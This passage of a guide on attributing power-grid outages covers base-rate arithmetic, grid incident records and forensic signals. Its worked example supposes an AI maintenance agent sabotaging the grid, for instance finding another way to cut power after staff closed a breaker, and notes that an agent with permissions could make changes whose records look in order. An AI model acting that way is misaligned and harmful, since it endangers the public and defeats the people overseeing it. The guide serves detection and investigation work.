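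Investigators can get the same figure from a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another. Here it is 95% divided by 2%, or 47.5. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 47.5 gives about 1 to 21. If investigators then find independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50, the odds rise to about 2.4 to 1, or about a 70% chance of an attack. A third independent finding with a ratio of 10 would raise that chance to 96%.

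False alarms limit such a program more than missed attacks do. In this example, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real from 4.5% to only 4.8%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* made this argument about programs that watch computers for break-ins. An earlier version (Axelsson, 1999) estimated that these programs might need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, depending on how rare break-ins are.

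### Is 1 in 1,000 a realistic rate?

American utilities report serious disturbances to the government on form DOE-417, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Disturbance Events (OE-417) Annual Summaries* go back to 2000. *Mapping Disruption Sources in the Power Grid and Implications for Resilience* (Golan and Mohammadi, 2022) analysed the 2,286 incidents reported from 2012 to 2021. Three categories made up 76% of them: severe weather, system operations, and a group that combines physical attacks, vandalism and sabotage. At face value, malicious acts account for far more than 1 in 1,000 incidents.

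But these reports are a poor guide to what causes outages. Utilities must report a physical attack that could affect the grid even if nothing fails, but they have to report an ordinary fault only if its effects are large enough, such as a loss of 300 megawatts for 15 minutes. The attack category also includes suspected attacks, which Golan and Mohammadi think utilities may over-report.

Regional figures show that most of these incidents are minor. WECC oversees reliability on the western North American grid, and its *State of the Interconnection 2025* (2025) counts 220 physical security incidents in 2024, up from 107 the year before. Very few of the 220 affected the grid, and most of the increase came from one organisation that reported many more minor incidents. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) found that most of the 2025 reports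 in Texas concerned substation intrusions and copper theft. Copper thieves may well cause an outage without intending to. In one Texas case, people tried to enter a wind farm with instructions to work on a bitcoin-mining machine that the site did not have.

Cyberattacks are much rarer in the records. WECC counted four cyber incidents in 2024. NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025) says that utilities filed 16 reports under its mandatory rule in four years, and that no incident was serious enough to count as a compromise or disruption of an important grid system. RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026) reports that utilities filed only one in 2025.

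At the 2012–2021 average of about 229 disturbances a year, those four years would have had roughly 900. If none of them was a successful cyberattack, the rule of three used earlier would put the true rate below about 1 in 300. That limit is compatible with an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000, but also with one of 1 in 100,000.

The calculation also assumes that utilities recognise attacks when they happen, but staff at the smaller Polish plant did not. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, a study of how investigators identify intruders, Rid and Buchanan (2014) observe that organisations may not investigate an intrusion that did no obvious damage. Texas RE says the strictest security controls now cover a much smaller share of the grid's equipment than they did a decade ago, because many small wind, solar and battery plants have joined. Attacks on these plants could easily be missing from the count.

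There are hardly any very large failures to count. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) lists only two events from 2020 to 2024 that reached Category 3 on its severity scale and were not caused by weather. Two events are too few to calculate a rate of 1 in 1,000, so investigators should repeat the calculation with other rates. The two pieces of evidence that gave a 70% chance of attack would give 19% if 1 in 10,000 disturbances were malicious, and 96% if 1 in 100 were.

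### Evidence that only looks independent

The jump from 4.5% to 70% is valid only if the second finding is independent of the first. Suppose the second finding appears in every attack and in 2% of ordinary disturbances. If it is independent, it will appear in about 40 of the program's 1,998 false alarms. That leaves 95 attacks among 135 cases, or 70%.

Now suppose both findings come from a control-centre log with a slow clock. The program raises an alarm because a breaker command seems to come before the fault it was responding to. An analyst reading the same log then sees nothing before the command that would justify it. The clock error produced both findings, so many of the false alarms will show the second finding too. If half of the false alarms do, there are 95 attacks among 1,094 cases, and the chance of an attack is about 9%.

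Investigators can check whether two findings are independent by asking whether one innocent mistake could have produced both. Logs from a different organisation are usually independent, as the mobile operator's were in Poland. Several news reports of one security company's findings are not, so investigators should count them as one piece of evidence.

### How the signals compare

The table shows which of the three questions each signal mainly helps answer: whether anyone acted without authority, whether the act caused the outage or made it worse, and who or what did it and why.

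| Signal | Question | Published cases | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical reconstruction of every step | Cause | Explained Virginia in 2024; left gaps in Spain in 2025 | Fault recordings, relay records and settings |
| Commands or setting changes with no authorised source | Unauthorised act, and sometimes cause | Helped in Ukraine in 2015; misled in Oldsmar in 2021 | Relay and SCADA records, approved settings, work orders |
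| Intrusion evidence | Unauthorised act | Helped in Poland in 2025; misled in Illinois in 2011 and Mumbai in 2020 | Login and network logs, copies of memory and drives |
| Joint failures with no physical path between them | Unauthorised act, weakly | Helped in Poland; looked suspicious in Virginia | Synchronised event times, lists of shared software and settings |
| Speed and shape of the cascade | Cause, weakly | Looked suspicious in Spain | Phasor measurements, a simulation of the grid that day |
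| Signs of automation | Who or what, weakly | Helped Anthropic in 2025, alongside its own logs | Network logs with precise times |
| Provider logs | Who or what, and why | Revealed the Medicare breach in 2026 | The AI company's logs, matched to the utility's |
| Claims of responsibility and intelligence reports | Who, and why | A false claim followed the 2003 blackout | The original claim or intelligence, and facts to check it against |

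### Physical reconstruction

A good physical reconstruction is the best evidence of cause, and can show that an alarming pattern had an ordinary cause. In September 2025, nine power plants on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula switched off and more than 2 million customers lost power. The International Energy Agency reports that maintenance work on high-voltage lines triggered the failure.

A reconstruction that starts after the first breaker opened fits sabotage and an ordinary fault equally well as the initiating event (a likelihood ratio of 1). If relay records and a burnt component show why that breaker opened, there is little left for sabotage to explain.

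A gap in the reconstruction of an outage is only weak evidence of sabotage, because ordinary outages often go unexplained. In Texas in 2025, "unknown" was among the three leading causes of sustained outages on 345-kilovolt lines, along with two kinds of equipment failure.

### Commands, settings and intrusions

A command with no authorised source is the most direct evidence of interference. If relay records show that the command opened the first breaker, they also establish the cause of the failure more clearly than any other computer evidence. Investigators first need to check for innocent explanations, such as a staff member using remote access or forgetting to record a change.

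A setting that is merely wrong is much weaker evidence. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 incorrect protection operations on the western grid in the last three months of 2025, against 1,223 total operations. Incorrect settings caused 17 of them, more than any other cause, and staff errors that left equipment in the wrong state caused another 10. Before treating a bad setting as a sign of sabotage, investigators would want to know when it changed, which account changed it and whether a work order covered the change. If an AI agent had permission to make changes, those records might all be in order, so investigators would need to compare the change with the agent's task.

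Signs of an intrusion often have nothing to do with the outage. One American utility that reported an incident in 2024 had about 20 user accounts locked by failed login attempts, which had no effect on the grid. Suppose investigators would find traces of an intruder after 90% of attacks, but also at 10% of utilities on any ordinary day. The likelihood ratio is then 9, so finding traces raises a 0.1% chance of attack only to 0.9%. The ratio is much higher if investigators can show that the intruder reached the equipment that failed, a step that officials skipped in Illinois.

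Resemblance to an earlier attack is also weak evidence of sabotage. In Control Global, the control system consultant Joe Weiss described a utility that lost communication with hundreds of high-voltage relays and had to restart them by hand. The effects were much like those of the malware linked to the 2016 Ukrainian outage, but the failure was connected with security testers' software, and the utility told Weiss there was no malware. He concluded that some events cannot be clearly identified as attacks. He is probably right if investigators look only at the relays, but the testers' schedule and the utility's network logs could show whether the test software had contacted those relays just before they failed.

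### Joint failures and fast cascades

Joint failures should now look less suspicious than they once did. Texas RE observed 12 incidents in 2025 in which large electricity users, such as data centres, failed to ride through a grid disturbance. The American Public Power Association (2026), summarising NERC's latest annual review, reports that data centres cut their demand by more than 1,000 megawatts twice in 2025, and by more than 100 megawatts many more times. An investigator who sees dozens of sites disconnect together should first check what equipment and settings they share.

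The signal gets stronger as investigators rule out shared causes, such as a faulty update in the Polish case. If the failed equipment has no supplier, software, weather or power source in common, coordination becomes a serious possibility even before anyone finds an intruder.

The speed and size of a cascade deserve the least weight. Simulated attacks have produced fast cascades, but the Iberian grid collapsed in 27 seconds without an attack. In late 2025, two transmission events on the western grid involved 18 outages each, which WECC says appears to be unprecedented in the last decade. Engineers should find out why, but a record size is not evidence of an attack rather than a fault.

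The order of failures is more informative because investigators can compare it with the order that physics predicts. For example, the earlier check looked at whether the Iberian plants disconnected first where voltage was highest. But wrong settings could also change the expected order in an ordinary cascade.

### Automation, provider logs and outside intelligence

Signs of automation help show whether a person or a program carried out an intrusion, but they seldom distinguish AI from other software. Rid and Buchanan describe a US indictment of five Chinese military officers whose computers checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. This schedule suggests that people were directing the work. Activity that continues through the night suggests a program, but the program could be an ordinary script or an AI agent. Rid and Buchanan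 use timing to corroborate other evidence, and it should have the same modest role here.

Similar code can also connect two attacks, if the code is rare. Rid and Buchanan contrast widely used hacking tools, which are weak evidence of who used them, with the unusual code shared by Stuxnet and Duqu, two pieces of malware that researchers attributed to the same authors. Code that an AI system wrote in response to a common request is probably weak evidence too.

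An AI company's logs are the best source on what an agent was asked to do, but they cannot show that a breaker opened. In the earlier example of a breaker opening at 3:12 a.m., investigators would want the company's log to contain the command, the utility's network log to show it arriving, and the utility's relay record to show the breaker responding. Because the company has an interest in the outcome, outside investigators should examine its original logs, not a summary.

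The Cutting Sword of Justice's claim of responsibility for the 2012 cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco was more credible than the claim that followed the 2003 blackout. But even a true claim may not reveal who directed the group. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that the group's members were local Shia activists and assuming, without enough evidence, that Iran had directed them.

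Intelligence reports can supply evidence missing from computer records. In 1998, in a case known as Moonlight Maze, investigators discovered intruders in the networks of the US Defense Department, NASA and several other organisations. They could not identify the intruders from computer evidence alone. After adding intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings taken over time, they attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Outsiders cannot check such sources, which is also a problem with the official accusations over the Polish attack. An intelligence report about a hostile group also does little to explain why a particular breaker opened.

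### Comparing rival explanations

Investigators usually have several explanations to compare, and a finding against one may not help them choose among the others. Rid and Buchanan recommend using technical and other evidence to form competing hypotheses and testing each one. The most useful findings are those that only some of the hypotheses predict.

Suppose investigators have established that a breaker opened on a remote command with no work order. They consider four explanations and give each a rough starting probability (all numbers in this example are invented). They then learn that the commands arrived faster than a person could type, which they would expect in 5% of employee mistakes, 50% of human attacks and 90% of cases involving an AI agent. Next, an AI company's logs show that the utility's own maintenance agent sent the commands and that nobody asked it to cause harm. To allow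 for errors in the logs, the investigators put the chance of seeing such logs at 90% if an agent was responsible and 2% otherwise.

| Stage | Employee's mistake | Human attack | AI agent's mistake | Sabotage by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 15% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| After learning how fast the commands came | 25% | 47% | 25% | 3% |
| After seeing the provider logs | 2% | 4% | 85% | 9% |

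The speed of the commands makes a human attack the leading explanation for a while, because attackers often use scripts. The logs are then strong evidence that the agent sent the commands. But a mistake by the agent remains nine times as likely as sabotage, as it was at the start, because neither finding is evidence of what the agent was trying to do. A reader who looked only at the last column could mistake the rise in the probability of sabotage from 0.5% to 9% for evidence of intent. To tell sabotage from a mistake, investigators would need evidence of the agent's aim, such as whether it found another way to cut the power after staff closed the breaker.

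Rid and Buchanan warn that formal methods like this arithmetic can give a false impression of precision and conceal a lack of insight, and they deliberately did not write their guide to attribution as a checklist. The warning is fair, since nobody has measured how often an agent's mistakes look like this. The arithmetic is still useful for finding errors in an argument, such as ignoring the base rate or counting one log twice. Investigators should use ranges for the uncertain numbers and rely on the result only if the leading explanation stays the same across those ranges.

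Investigators should also write down what each explanation predicts before they open a new set of records. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that the records fit what they already believed. Rid and Buchanan note that managers and analysts may lean towards the findings they expect, and that this bias can get worse as reports move up an organisation.

### Stating confidence

Attribution is a matter of degree, according to Rid and Buchanan, and certainty usually falls as the questions become broader. Investigators can often establish from technical traces how an intruder got in, but deciding who was responsible and why takes more assumptions and judgement. For an outage, investigators also have to show that the interference disrupted the power supply.

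A single statement such as "we have moderate confidence that this was an AI attack" hides these differences. In the 3:12 a.m. case, before the AI company has replied, investigators might write that the breaker almost certainly opened on a remote command, because the relay and control-centre records agree. They might add that the command very probably started the outage and was probably unauthorised, and that they do not know whether a person or an AI agent sent it. Engineers could act on the first two findings at once, while officials would know not to accuse anyone yet.

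Readers interpret words such as "probably" differently, so it helps to attach a range of percentages to each. Investigators should also say how reliable the estimate is. A 70% estimate based on three well-preserved records deserves more trust than one that would fall to 19% under a slightly different assumption about how common attacks are.

The report should name the missing record that would change the conclusion most. Here that would be the AI company's log. Requesting the log publicly would also make it harder for the company to let it expire.
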